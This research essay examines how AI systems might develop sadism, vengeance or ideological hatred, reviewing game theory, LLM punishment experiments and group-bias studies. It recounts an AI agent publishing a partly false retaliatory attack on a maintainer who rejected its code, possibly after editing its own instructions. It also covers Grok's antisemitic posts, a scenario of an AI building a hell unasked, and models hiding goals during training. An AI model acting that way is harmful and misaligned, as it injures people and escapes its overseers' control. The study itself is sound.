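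An ordinary coding mistake can make a system competently pursue the opposite of its goal, but this is weak evidence that sadism could arise by accident. The model was trained to produce text that people disliked, and it had no way to act on anyone. A similar mistake would produce something like sadism only if the original objective measured suffering or well-being. For example, if developers trained a system to reduce distress among helpline callers, a reversed sign would reward it for increasing their distress. The developers would probably notice quickly, unless the reversal affected only rare situations that their tests missed.

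Partial reversals are much more common. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, call flipped preferences "ubiquitous" in human feedback, meaning that the recorded choice is the opposite of what the rater really preferred. Their method starts from the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*)),

where *a* and *b* are the qualities of the two answers.

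If the better answer would normally get a share *p* of the labels, and a share *ε* of all labels flips at random, it gets *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)*p*. With *p* at 0.9 and a fifth of the labels flipped, it still gets 74 per cent, so the model learns to prefer it, though from weaker evidence. The model learns to prefer the worse answer only when more than half of the labels flip. With 60 per cent flipped, for example, the better answer gets 42 per cent.

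That makes a general reversal through careless labeling very unlikely, but Xu and colleagues argue that labels are more likely to be flipped for some pairs of answers than for others. A model could then learn the right preference on nearly all questions but the opposite one on a particular kind. They address this by estimating the chance of a flip for each pair and accounting for it in training.

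### Remedies and their risks

Macé and colleagues suggest scoring agents on absolute rather than relative performance, which would remove the advantage of sabotage in the example above. If developers need the agents to compete, they could add a reward for benefiting the rival. If an agent gains *w* points for each point its rival scores and loses *w* for each point its rival loses, sabotage is worth 5 − 4*w*. Building is still worth 3, so it becomes the better choice once *w* is above ½.

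They also propose changing what agents learn from. Developers could replace games in which one side's gain is the other's loss with tasks that teach the same skills, filter spiteful examples out of human data, and tell the people who provide demonstrations how to behave in a conflict. Human negotiators often wrongly assume that any gain for the other side is a loss for them, and a model that imitates them could learn the same assumption. Finally, developers could search for situations that provoke an agent into conflict and penalize any spite they find.

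Some useful training is competitive by design. In debate, a proposed method for supervising advanced AI, two systems argue against each other so that a human can judge which is right. Macé and colleagues do not want to interfere with this method. Developers also sometimes want agents to punish bad behavior, so they need a test that distinguishes spite from reasonable punishment, but no good one exists yet.

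The remedies also might not last. Macé and colleagues expect them to matter most if developers fail to give an AI system the goals they intended. An AI's early habits might become its final goals. Developers would then have to predict which habits a training method produces and which goals those habits will turn into. Alternatively, the final goals might depend only on the training objective and the kinds of solution that networks tend to find. Less competitive objectives could still help in that case, unless networks tend towards systems that behave well in training but hide other goals.

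Another worry is that a less spiteful AI would be easier to exploit. If a competitor knows the system gets no satisfaction from a fight that harms both sides, it may offer a worse deal and expect the system to accept. Macé and colleagues reply that competitors often won't know how spiteful a system is, or will have committed to a strategy before they find out. They add that if the system has the wrong goals, people lose less when others exploit it. On balance, Macé and colleagues think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

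Their reply works better for some kinds of spite than for others. Spite can serve as a commitment device only if others notice it, and they would then also notice its absence. Spite that comes from relative scoring or imitating people does not depend on being noticed, so developers could remove it with less risk of inviting exploitation.

Research on sadism could do harm by spreading the ideas it studies. An agent that creates suffering on a vast scale for its own sake is very unlikely by default, so even a small increase in the number of people or machines that take up the idea might outweigh the benefits of the research. But discussing sadism openly might also strengthen people's aversion to it.

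Researchers can partly test this worry for language models, because what they publish may end up in training data. Tice and colleagues varied how much text about badly behaved AI their models learned from, and a similar experiment could vary the amount of text about sadism.

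## Vengeance and retribution

Vengeance has the clearest strategic use of the motives behind human atrocities, because people are less likely to wrong someone who is sure to retaliate. Training could make an AI system vengeful for the same reason, even without human examples to copy.

### Why a taste for revenge pays

The economist Robert Frank illustrated the advantage of being vengeful in *Passions within Reason* (1988). Jones owns a $200 briefcase, which Smith would like to steal before moving to a distant city. Jones could get it back and send Smith to jail by going to court, but he would lose $300 in earnings. If Jones cares only about money, he will let the theft go, and if Smith knows this, he can steal safely. If Jones is the sort of man who would go to court out of anger, a theft costs him $300 instead of $200, but Smith, who does not want to go to jail, will probably leave the briefcase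 alone.

The angry man loses less money than a calm man if his temper prevents more than a third of thefts. Six thefts would cost a calm man $1,200. The angry man loses that much after four, so he does better if thieves rob him three times or fewer instead of six.

Anger works here as a commitment device, and Macé and colleagues think training could select for spite because it works the same way. The angry man goes to court because he wants to. He could still back down, unlike a driver in a game of Chicken who has thrown out the steering wheel.

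A man who hid his vengefulness would suffer the losses of taking revenge without deterring anyone. A calm man who could convincingly fake a temper would do best, because he would deter people without those losses. Frank's answer was that strong emotions are hard to fake. An AI system can't show anger by turning red, but its developers may run thousands of copies of it, and anyone who has dealt with one copy has a good idea of how the others will react. A reputation for revenge could therefore be more useful to an AI system than to a person.

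McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak (2013) argue in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* that natural selection favored a system for revenge because retaliation taught aggressors and onlookers to expect less gain from exploiting the avenger. They reject the view that the desire for revenge is a kind of illness, though they report that it is a causal factor in 10 to 20 per cent of homicides worldwide.

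They describe this effect with the welfare tradeoff ratio, which measures how much weight one person gives another's welfare compared with his own. Someone with a ratio of 1/2 towards you would make you lose up to 2 units to gain 1 for himself. At 0 he is indifferent to your welfare, and below 0 he would accept a loss to hurt you. Revenge raises an aggressor's ratio towards the avenger, out of caution rather than affection. The ratio also explains why people resent deliberate harm more than accidents, since they learn nothing from an accident about how much the other person cares about them.

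Revenge can also destroy a relationship that was worth keeping. McCullough and colleagues therefore propose that people evolved a system for forgiveness as well, which restrains revenge when the relationship is valuable and the offender is unlikely to repeat the harm. A training process that selected for retaliation would not necessarily produce a similar restraint.

### Revenge beyond deterrence

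Macé and colleagues cite *Revenge*, a review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand (2019), as evidence that people do not consciously think about deterrence when they decide how to take revenge. People may also take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence.

The evolutionary account does not require avengers to think about deterrence, just as people eat because they are hungry, not because they have worked out how many calories they need. Revenge that could not deter anyone is harder to explain. Macé and colleagues suggest that the urge may have evolved for deterrence and now also arises where it cannot deter, or that it evolved partly for other reasons. The first explanation seems plausible to the extent that our ancestors lived in small groups, where word of any revenge would soon spread, so an urge to retaliate without first checking for witnesses would have done them little harm.

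Elshout, Nelissen and colleagues (2019) question the deterrent effect of revenge in *Real-life revenge may not effectively deter norm violations*, and the psychologist Mario Gollwitzer told the Association for Psychological Science that revenge is generally unlikely to satisfy the avenger. Someone could therefore want revenge, take it, and neither deter anyone nor enjoy it. He would still be vengeful in the sense that matters here, because the wish for revenge guides what he does.

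If training rewards an AI system for retaliating, it could go wrong in the same way and retaliate even when this deters nobody. Macé and colleagues add that it may be simpler for a network to learn a preference for punishing wrongdoers than to work out each time whether punishment would be worthwhile.

### Punishment that never happens

Repeated games show why training might not correct an excessively harsh agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. These are the points a player receives:

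| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In a single game, defecting is better whatever the other player does. Now suppose that after each round there is a probability *δ* (the discount factor) of another one, and that an agent cooperates until its partner defects, then defects for ever. A partner who always cooperates can expect

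3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3 / (1 − *δ*).

A partner who defects from the start gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, or

5 + *δ* / (1 − *δ*).

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*) + *δ*, which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/2. Permanent retaliation can therefore sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least one half. If *δ* is 0.9, a cooperator expects 30 points and a defector 14.

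Such harshness is often unnecessary. At the same *δ*, an agent that defects for only two rounds and then resumes cooperating would also deter its partner from defecting.

| Response to a defection (*δ* = 0.9) | Partner's score from cooperating | Partner's score from defecting at the start | Later points each player loses after an accidental defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect for two rounds, then forgive | 30 | 28.6 | 3.4 |
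| Defect for ever | 30 | 14 | 18 |

Two agents that never forgive a defection will cooperate in every round and score 30 each, as two forgiving agents would. Since neither agent ever carries out its punishment, training on their scores would not favor the milder agent. Macé and colleagues use permanent retaliation as a toy example of this problem. A far crueler punishment would be just as hard to detect, because the agents would not use it until someone defected after deployment.

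The argument has two limits. First, agents usually do not cooperate from the start of training, so they carry out punishments while they learn and lose points when those punishments are harsh. Second, if an agent sometimes defects by accident, each player loses 18 points under permanent retaliation but only 3.4 under the milder response, so training would favor forgiveness. Developers could add such mistakes on purpose.

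Even if training did not discourage harsh punishment, that alone would not push a model towards it. The severity of the punishment would depend on other influences, such as what is simplest for the network to learn or what the model absorbed from human writing.

### Experiments in which punishment emerged

Punishment has emerged among AI agents, though in the clearest case it came from a search over written rules. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) put six agents running on the same OpenAI model into a public goods game. Each agent received 10 tokens a round and could put any number into a shared pool, which the software multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among the six. An agent that contributed all 10 tokens got only 2.5 back from its own contribution, so it could save 7.5 by contributing nothing. Agents could also pay 1 token to make another agent lose 3.

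In one version, a search program used a language model to generate sets of rules and kept those that gave the best results for the group. Under the resulting rule, every agent should contribute all its tokens and spend 1 token punishing anyone who contributed less. If all five other agents did this, a free rider would save 7.5 tokens but lose 15 to punishment.

In another version, the agents proposed rules and voted on them. They did not propose costly punishment in any of 30 runs across three games, although one of their typical rules was a 5 per cent penalty for low contributions. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that a group governing itself is reluctant to sanction its own members.

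The rules found by the search were also inflexible. When the researchers cut the multiplier to 0.75, each contribution destroyed value, but the rules still required agents to contribute and to punish those who didn't. These groups scored 0.477 on a combined measure of productivity, survival and harm, while groups that wrote their own rules scored 0.536. Like some human revenge, the punishment continued after it stopped serving its purpose. But the agents punished because their instructions required it, so the experiment does not show that they had developed a desire to punish. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, might have a different effect.

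*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* tested for retaliation more directly. In this 2026 experiment, two agents repeatedly picked numbers, much as rival firms decide how much to produce. When the researchers made one agent betray the other by choosing 5.625, the other chose 5. When the first agent then dropped to 2.5, which the paper treats as an apology, the other returned to a cooperative 3.75.

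The paper's profit formula suggests self-interest as an explanation for what looks like revenge followed by forgiveness. Both agents would settle on 5 if each looked after its own profit. The most profitable reply to the betrayal was about 4.69, and by choosing 5 the agent gave up only about 0.1 of a unit of profit. An agent that merely stopped cooperating would have acted in almost the same way.

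Other agents punish without retaliating. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) added a punishment stage to a public goods game and found a correlation close to zero between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt out in the next. Many of the agents punished the highest contributors from the first round, before they had been punished themselves. People sometimes punish generous contributors too, and can do so in retaliation. These agents more likely failed to understand the game, and a larger model tended to punish low contributors instead.

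### How readily language models punish

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models with people, covering 796,100 decisions by 4,068 model agents and 1,159 adults. In its game, one player divides 30 points between himself and another player. An observer with 10 points of her own can then give up a randomly set number of them, from 0 to 9, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Every round involves new players, so the observer cannot gain by changing anyone's later behavior.

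All four models in the study punished more often than people did. People punished more as the division became more unequal, and less as the cost of punishing rose. The models mostly accepted an equal split, but their punishment rate jumped as soon as the divider kept 16 points and gave away 14, and it rose little as the split became more unequal. The cost of punishing also affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when the cost was higher.

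The game fixed the severity of the punishment, so an observer who thought a fine of 2 points would be fair could not impose one. Taking all 16 points from someone who kept one more than his fair share looks vindictive, but it was the only punishment available. The results therefore show how readily models punish, but don't show how severe a punishment they would choose.

The number of agents also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because Liu and colleagues created them by giving each of four models 1,017 descriptions based on the age, gender and psychological test scores of human participants. The models are now old (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, and versions of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from the first half of 2025), and newer ones may behave differently.

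Liu and colleagues' estimate of how much more DeepSeek-V3 punished than people did also contains an error. They report a regression coefficient of 18.33 and an odds ratio of 8.4. The odds ratio should be *e* raised to the power of the coefficient, as it is for the other three models apart from rounding, but *e*^18.33 is about 91 million. A coefficient that large often means that a model punished almost every time in some conditions, which prevents the regression from producing a sensible estimate. Neither figure reliably measures how much more punitive DeepSeek-V3 was.

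Liu and colleagues think that something like emotion drove the punishment. Overall, models punished more when they had to rate their emotions before deciding, and most reported feeling better after punishing an unfair divider than after accepting the division. People showed the same pattern. But asking a model about its feelings also signals that people get angry in this kind of situation. Researchers could test the emotional explanation by checking whether an internal representation of anger becomes active during the game, and whether weakening it reduces punishment.

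*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In one game, the model had given its partner 50 points and received nothing in return. In another, it saw one participant take points from someone else. In both, it could give up 6 points to make the offender lose 30. The table shows how often each model did so in 100 trials.

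| Model | Partner gave the model nothing | Offender took from someone else |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 | 100 |

OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models punished less than the ordinary ones in both games. DeepSeek's and Anthropic's punished less when they were the victims but more on behalf of someone else. Liu and colleagues also found that reasoning models attended more to the cost of punishing. Reasoning therefore often weakens the tendency to punish.

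GPT-4o's results are particularly hard to explain as vengeance. We would expect a vengeful agent to care most about wrongs done to itself, but GPT-4o punished far more often on behalf of a stranger. The comparison is imperfect, because taking someone's points is worse than failing to give any. Still, GPT-4o seems to have applied a rule about fairness rather than sought revenge.

None of these games required much sacrifice. The human participants in *Outraged AI* could exchange their points for a little money, but points are of no use to a language model unless it was trained to value them. Even the human results may not reflect ordinary life. Macé and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether people punish on behalf of strangers outside the laboratory as they do inside it.

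A better test of vengeance is whether an agent still punishes when nobody will know. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) found that people simulated by a language model punished 16 percentage points less often in private. The paper attributes this drop to concern for reputation and the remaining punishment to intrinsic motives. But the model was playing people with assigned personalities, so the results may only reflect its predictions of how such people behave. The model punished every time when it wasn't assigned a personality.

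Models may also recognize famous experiments from their training text. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open models on well-known games, including the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Swapping the order of two actions in the instructions reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. In a version of the ultimatum game, players received 40 points for rejecting an offer, so they scored more by rejecting any offer below 40. Only one model set its threshold at 40. A model's choices are poor evidence of a lasting preference for cooperation or revenge if they depend so heavily on wording and so little on payoffs.

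Some evidence suggests that models cite revenge as a motive less often than people do. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) used a story about Stephan, an insurance employee who learns that his colleagues have misled customers and either reports them or keeps quiet. When researchers asked people to explain what he did, between 8.5 and 16.3 per cent of answers, depending on his choice, mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at his colleagues. Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, gave such a motive in at most 1 per cent of its answers, though it mentioned malice more often when the story gave it a reason to. Explaining someone's behavior is different from having a motive, but we would not expect this result if training on human text simply made models quick to see vengeance in what people do.

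### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free graphing tool downloaded about 130 million times a month. He turned down the agent's proposed change because the project requires a human who understands the code to take part in every contribution. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) gives his account of what followed.

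The agent searched his past contributions and the wider internet for material about him. It then published a post claiming that he had rejected the code out of prejudice, because he felt threatened by AI and wanted to protect "his little fiefdom". Some of the details were false. In a second post, it listed "Fight back" among the lessons it had learned.

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it to work on its own. According to The Shamblog, the agent published the attack eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. It posted an apology during the same period but did not take the attack down.

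The person running the agent later came forward anonymously. In a statement that The Shamblog quotes, the operator called the project a "social experiment" in whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs and to blog often about its work, and otherwise mostly sent short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. The statement also says "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which makes little sense in context unless a "not" is missing.

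The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to "let humans or AI bully or intimidate you". But it also had instructions to choose "charm over cruelty" and not to be an asshole, and nothing in it called for revenge. The agent may have written some of its own instructions, because the file included an invitation to edit it and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" had appeared.

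Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent acted on its own at 75 per cent. He points out that it researched and wrote its long posts faster than a person could have, and that it would be strange for someone who only wanted to cause trouble to apologize. He gives a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, since nobody can verify the operator's story and the public record covers only what the agent did on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. He gives the remaining 5 per cent to a human pretending to be an AI, and if a person did order or write the attack, the motive was that person's.

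If the agent did act alone, revenge is the most obvious explanation. Soon after Shambaugh rejected its work, it attacked his character as well as his decision, and wrote of fighting back.

Shambaugh thinks the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code. If so, it harmed him as a means to an end, as an agent did when it pressured another maintainer in AISI's test later that year. In the post, the agent did urge readers to judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. But insulting a maintainer is not a promising way to win him over, and the agent does not seem to have offered to withdraw the post if he accepted the code.

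The agent may also have been imitating an aggrieved programmer. Many people have posted angrily online after a project rejected their contributions, and the personality file described someone who might well do the same. Public apologies after a backlash are just as familiar, so the agent's apology is weak evidence that its attitude had changed, and deleting the attack would have been better evidence.

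A real programmer who writes such a post usually wants both to embarrass the maintainer and to get his code accepted. A good imitation would express both motives, so the wording of the post cannot settle the matter.

The agent's behavior afterwards is more informative, and it gives little evidence of a vengeful motive. Shambaugh reports no further attacks, although the agent went on submitting code to other projects. There is also no sign that it gave anything up to hurt him, since a blog post takes an agent little effort and it had instructions to write them anyway. When the attack backfired, it apologized instead of pressing on. This does not rule out a brief vengeful impulse, since a person can take revenge once and then stop, but it counts against a lasting preference for revenge.

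Imitation seems the most likely explanation, with the agent playing a role that included pressuring the maintainer. Nobody can easily check whether something like anger drove the agent internally, because the operator had switched between models from several companies. Researchers could instead give various models the same personality file and have a simulated maintainer reject their code. If removing "Don't stand down" from the file ended the attacks, that would be evidence of imitation. They could also have the maintainer accept the code after an attack. Further attacks would then suggest vengeance, because an agent that only wanted its code accepted would have no reason to continue.

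## Ideological hatred in AI systems and in the people who direct them

Unlike a vengeful agent, who wants to hurt someone for what that person did, an ideological fanatic may want to hurt millions of people he has never met, because his doctrine classes them as enemies. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines this outlook by certainty, a division of people into good and evil camps, and readiness to use any means. The fanatic is certain about morals as well as facts, and regards doubt as evil. According to a Khmer Rouge slogan, for example, the ruling organization "cannot make mistakes".

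The most dangerous fanatics have all three features to a high degree. A Nazi who weighed the evidence fairly might change his mind, and a bigot who refuses to use violence does much less damage.

People can hold strong moral convictions without being fanatics. Martin Luther King Jr. held radical views for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, looked for allies across racial lines and opposed violence. Fanaticism also differs from malevolence, which includes traits such as psychopathy and sadism. Hitler, Stalin and Mao were probably both fanatical and malevolent, but many who join fanatical movements are ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty, and others are conformists or opportunists. Malevolent people mostly want things for themselves, so they will often accept a deal, while fanatics are more likely to see any compromise as a betrayal.

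### The death toll

The essay counts 253 million deaths from mass violence since 1800, including only episodes that killed more than 500,000 people. It attributes 174 million of these deaths (69 per cent) to fanatical actors and 40 million to actors who were not fanatical, which leaves 39 million in neither group. It calls fanaticism a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities, meaning only that it was among the few most important causes.

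The two exceptions are King Leopold II's rule over the Congo, where the main motive was greed, and the First World War, which arose mainly from competition between great powers. Even in these cases, colonial racism and fervent nationalism played a part.

The compilers say they are not historians and are unsure about many of their classifications. They split the Second World War into three entries. Their totals for the Congo and for two rebellions in nineteenth-century China include deaths from disease and hunger. The compilers estimate that direct violence caused only about half the deaths in the rebellions. Adjusting for world population would probably have moved the Napoleonic Wars into the top ten and reduced the number of fanatical entries from eight to seven.

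The figure of 174 million also does not measure how many people would have lived if nobody had been a fanatic. Fanatical regimes fought wars for land and power too, and some of those wars might have happened without fanaticism.

The count leaves out accidental famines such as that of Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed around 30 million people. The compilers blame that famine on delusional theories about farming. If they are right, it shows how much harm dogmatic certainty can do even when nobody wants the victims to suffer.

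### Which features an AI system could have

An AI system could easily have something like a fanatic's certainty and readiness to use any means. If its goal is fixed, nothing it learns will count as a reason to change that goal, although it may be open-minded about facts. If it also gives no weight to anyone's welfare, it will use whatever means work best. The indifferent superintelligence that Bostrom and Omohundro described has both traits without hating anyone.

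Dividing people into good and evil camps adds a wish to harm, at least when followers of the doctrine believe that the evil camp deserves to suffer. Followers of some other doctrines only want to convert outsiders or keep them at a distance. Those who wish to harm the evil camp feel spite towards everyone in it, whatever each person has done. An AI system could acquire this spite through training that resembles the conditions in which humans evolved, or by learning from what people write.

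### How hostility to outsiders might evolve

A common evolutionary explanation for hostility to outsiders is that our ancestors lived in groups that fought over food and territory, and groups whose members helped one another and attacked outsiders tended to replace groups that did not. It takes very little to trigger this hostility. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko et al., 2023) cites experiments in which people began to discriminate as soon as researchers divided them by something as trivial as whether they preferred the painter Klee or Kandinsky.

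The explanation has to account for the harm that fighting does to the individual fighter. Suppose two teams of ten agents compete for 100 points, which the winners share equally. An agent that joins the attack loses 2 points and raises its team's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. On average, joining changes the agent's own score by 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1 point and its team's total by 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 8 points. Fighters will therefore disappear if developers keep the agents with the best individual scores, but spread if developers keep the teams with the best totals.

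To reproduce the human conditions, training would therefore need rival teams, a prize that one team can win only at the other's expense, a way to tell the teams apart, and selection by team score. Even then, the agents might attack only to win the prize. Developers could check by removing the prize. Agents that still gave up points to hurt the other team would have something closer to hatred.

The choice of opponent in training would also matter. Developers often train an agent against copies of itself, so the same network plays on both sides. It could learn to be hostile to whoever is on the opposing team, but not to any fixed group. An AI system could learn to hate a particular nation, or humans in general, only if that group were the opponent throughout training. A military program that always cast the same country as the enemy would come closest to meeting that condition.

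Loyalty within a group is weaker evidence of hostility than it may seem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face helped one another but showed no sign of wanting to hurt the company.

### Group bias in language models

The simpler way for an AI system to acquire ideological hatred is to copy it from human text. Hu and colleagues tested for this by having 56 language models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", collecting about two thousand sentences from each model. A separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. All but six models were more likely to write something negative after "They are" than after "We are".

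The researchers report the size of this bias as an odds ratio. If 10 per cent of the "we" sentences are negative, the odds of a negative sentence are 1 to 9. With an odds ratio of 2, the odds for the "they" sentences would be 2 to 9, so about 18 per cent would be negative. The last column of the table applies this calculation to the researchers' results, with the same invented starting point of 10 per cent.

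| Who wrote the sentences | Odds ratio for negative "they" sentences | Share negative, if 10% of "we" sentences are |
|---|---|---|
| People, in web text used for training | 1.69 | 16% |
| Language models, pooled | 2.15 | 19% |
| Smaller models before training on partisan posts | 1.82 | 17% |
| The same models afterwards | 6.50 | 42% |
| ChatGPT, in real conversations | 1.40 | 13% |
| Its users, in the same conversations | 2.20 | 20% |

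For 42 of the 56 models, the bias was statistically indistinguishable from that of the people whose writing models learn from. Further training to follow instructions reduced the hostility. ChatGPT was less hostile than its users. The partisan posts came from American Republicans and Democrats on Twitter, and a small model trained on the Republican posts wrote, "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America."

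This is good evidence that models copy hostility to outsiders, but poor evidence that they hate anyone. The classifier measures tone, and it counted a polite apology for an inconvenience as negative. More importantly, the "we" in these sentences is not the model's own group. For example, one model wrote that "we" were talented young people. The model that attacked Democrats would presumably have attacked Republicans if the researchers had trained it on the other party's posts, whereas someone who really hated a group would be harder to turn against a different one.

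The study also tested only the sentences the models wrote, not their actions. Researchers could assign agents to arbitrary teams, as in the Klee and Kandinsky experiments, and let them give up some of their own points to destroy the other team's. The newest models Hu and colleagues tested belong to GPT-4's generation, so running this experiment on current agents would be more useful than repeating the sentence test.

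Filtering the training text can reduce the bias. When Hu and colleagues removed both the hostile sentences about outsiders and the flattering ones about insiders from the partisan posts, the model trained on the rest was no more biased than before the partisan training, and possibly less. They used a small model and a narrow set of posts. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* is more doubtful about filtering all of a large model's training text, because attempts to block even narrow areas of knowledge have not worked well. A model that had never encountered *Mein Kampf* would also be worse at explaining what is wrong with it. The essay favors letting models learn about fanaticism and training them to reject it.

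### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. The company blamed an update that, for 16 hours, left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. It said the fault was independent of the language model behind Grok. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* adds that an outdated instruction in the system prompt, the hidden text that a chatbot receives before a conversation, had led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X. Israel National News quotes part of the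 instructions, which told Grok to "reply to the post just like a human" and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

Obedience explains some of this, since the instructions told Grok to be blunt and to sound human. But the wording that xAI blamed does not mention Jews or Hitler. Grok must have taken that content from the posts it was answering and from its training text, so a large part of the explanation is that it imitated a kind of outspoken character many people on the internet would recognize.

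A system that hated Jews would also treat them badly when no instruction or extremist post invited it to. PolitiFact reports that two months earlier Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted, which looks a little like that. However, users had discovered in February that someone had manipulated Grok's answers to stop it from naming Musk as a spreader of misinformation. Odd fixations in Grok's replies can therefore come from the people who write its instructions. PolitiFact attributes the repeated trouble to Grok's training material and instructions.

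xAI's claim that the language model had nothing to do with it is only partly convincing. The model had to be capable of writing praise for Hitler, and its training had not made it refuse. Researchers could give the same instructions to models from several companies and compare the replies. They could also have Grok do ordinary work without those instructions, such as ranking job applications, and check whether it marked down applicants with Jewish names. If it did, the July posts would look less like a performance.

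### When the principal supplies the hatred

An AI system could commit atrocities without hating anyone if its principal, the person or group it acts for, hates the victims. Past tyrants needed many people to carry out their wishes. Stalin's secret police, for example, needed many torturers to force hundreds of thousands of people to confess to treason they had not committed. Some people in such a system will refuse, warn the victims or run away, but a perfectly obedient machine would not.

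Machines also put more distance between a person and the harm he causes. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that the airmen who bombed Hiroshima probably could not have killed its inhabitants by hand. Ordering an AI system to kill might be even easier than dropping a bomb.

In their 2020 essay, Althaus and Baumann focused on leaders with malevolent personalities. They proposed developing tests of malevolence that are hard to cheat, which could help keep such people out of powerful positions. Those tests would miss a fanatic who is kind to everyone he knows but believes that heretics deserve endless torment, because the problem would be his doctrine, and his personality might be normal.

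Ordinary people who want wrongdoers to suffer usually have few people in mind and do not want the suffering to be extreme or permanent. Fanaticism can remove both limits. Fanatics may see everyone who disagrees with them as an enemy, and if they believe the enemy is irredeemable, no amount of punishment will seem enough to them.

A system that was too eager to please might even go beyond its orders. The essay imagines a believer whose AI tries to make the world match his scriptures. He expects the damned to suffer in hell, so the system builds one, although he never asked for it. The system would cause this harm to satisfy the user, without malice. The scenario is very speculative, and it requires a system clever enough to build a hell but without scruples about doing so.

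### Who would want a hell

To find out how common such wishes are, the essay's researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries. They kept only the 1,084 who passed attention checks, said they had answered honestly, and met a few other conditions. For example, they excluded people whose answers implied that far more than 100 per cent of humanity deserved either great happiness or endless pain.

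A participant met the combined test by doing all of the following:

- agreeing, with a score of at least 5 out of 7, that if there is no hell, people should create one where everyone evil suffers extremely and for ever
- choosing "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain
- answering that at least 1 per cent of all people deserve unbearable pain for ever.

In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 per cent of participants met the test, compared with 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. When the researchers replaced the first statement with one in which participants said they would create such a system themselves if they could, the figures were 7 to 11 per cent and 16 to 23 per cent respectively.

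The combined test is much stricter than a single question. In Pakistan, 51 per cent agreed with the statement about hell, but only 25 per cent also chose "Forever", and only 10.5 per cent passed all three parts. This large drop suggests that many people had not thought about their answers. Pakistan's data were the least reliable, since only 13 per cent of the participants there met the conditions for inclusion.

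The last part of the test may be less alarming than it sounds, because participants answered with a slider that ran from 0 to 100 per cent. If it moved in whole numbers, the smallest answer above zero was one per cent of humanity, or about 80 million people, even for someone who was thinking of a few hundred tyrants.

There are other reasons to doubt that these answers predict what people would do. Online participants earn more per hour if they answer quickly, and the researchers concede that some may have treated the question as a chance to express disapproval of evil people. The samples were not representative of their countries' populations. Christianity and Islam reserve the judgement of souls for God, so a believer could agree with the statement and still think it blasphemous for people to build a hell.

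Support for creating hell correlated with a measure of sadism at 0.25 and with several measures of fanaticism at 0.26 to 0.37, so the answers were not random. These correlations are weak (sadism accounts for roughly 6 per cent of the variation in support), but they are in the direction one would expect if some participants meant what they said.

The researchers' best reply is that AI might make it easier for people to act on their survey answers. At present, someone who wants his enemies to suffer forever has no way to arrange it. If he controlled a powerful AI system, he might only have to tell it what he wanted. But he would then be deciding about real victims, and many people who say harsh things in a survey would hesitate.

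Even a small chance that people would act on such wishes could matter if several people had that power. Suppose five people each controlled a superintelligent system, and each had an independent 12 per cent chance of meeting the combined test. The chance that at least one of them met it would be 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 47 per cent. If only a tenth of those who met the test would act on their wishes, the chance that at least one of the five would act falls to about 6 per cent. But rulers are not chosen at random. Ambitious fanatics may be more likely than others to seize power, while companies and democratic governments have some ability to keep them out.

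### Whether obedient AI is the greater danger

Based on the long-term risks from ideological fanaticism, the essay claims that the worst futures may come from obedient AI controlled by fanatics rather than from misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. Most wrong goals have nothing to do with suffering, but a fanatic might specifically ask an AI to cause it. The claim is about how bad the outcome would be and doesn't imply that it is likely.

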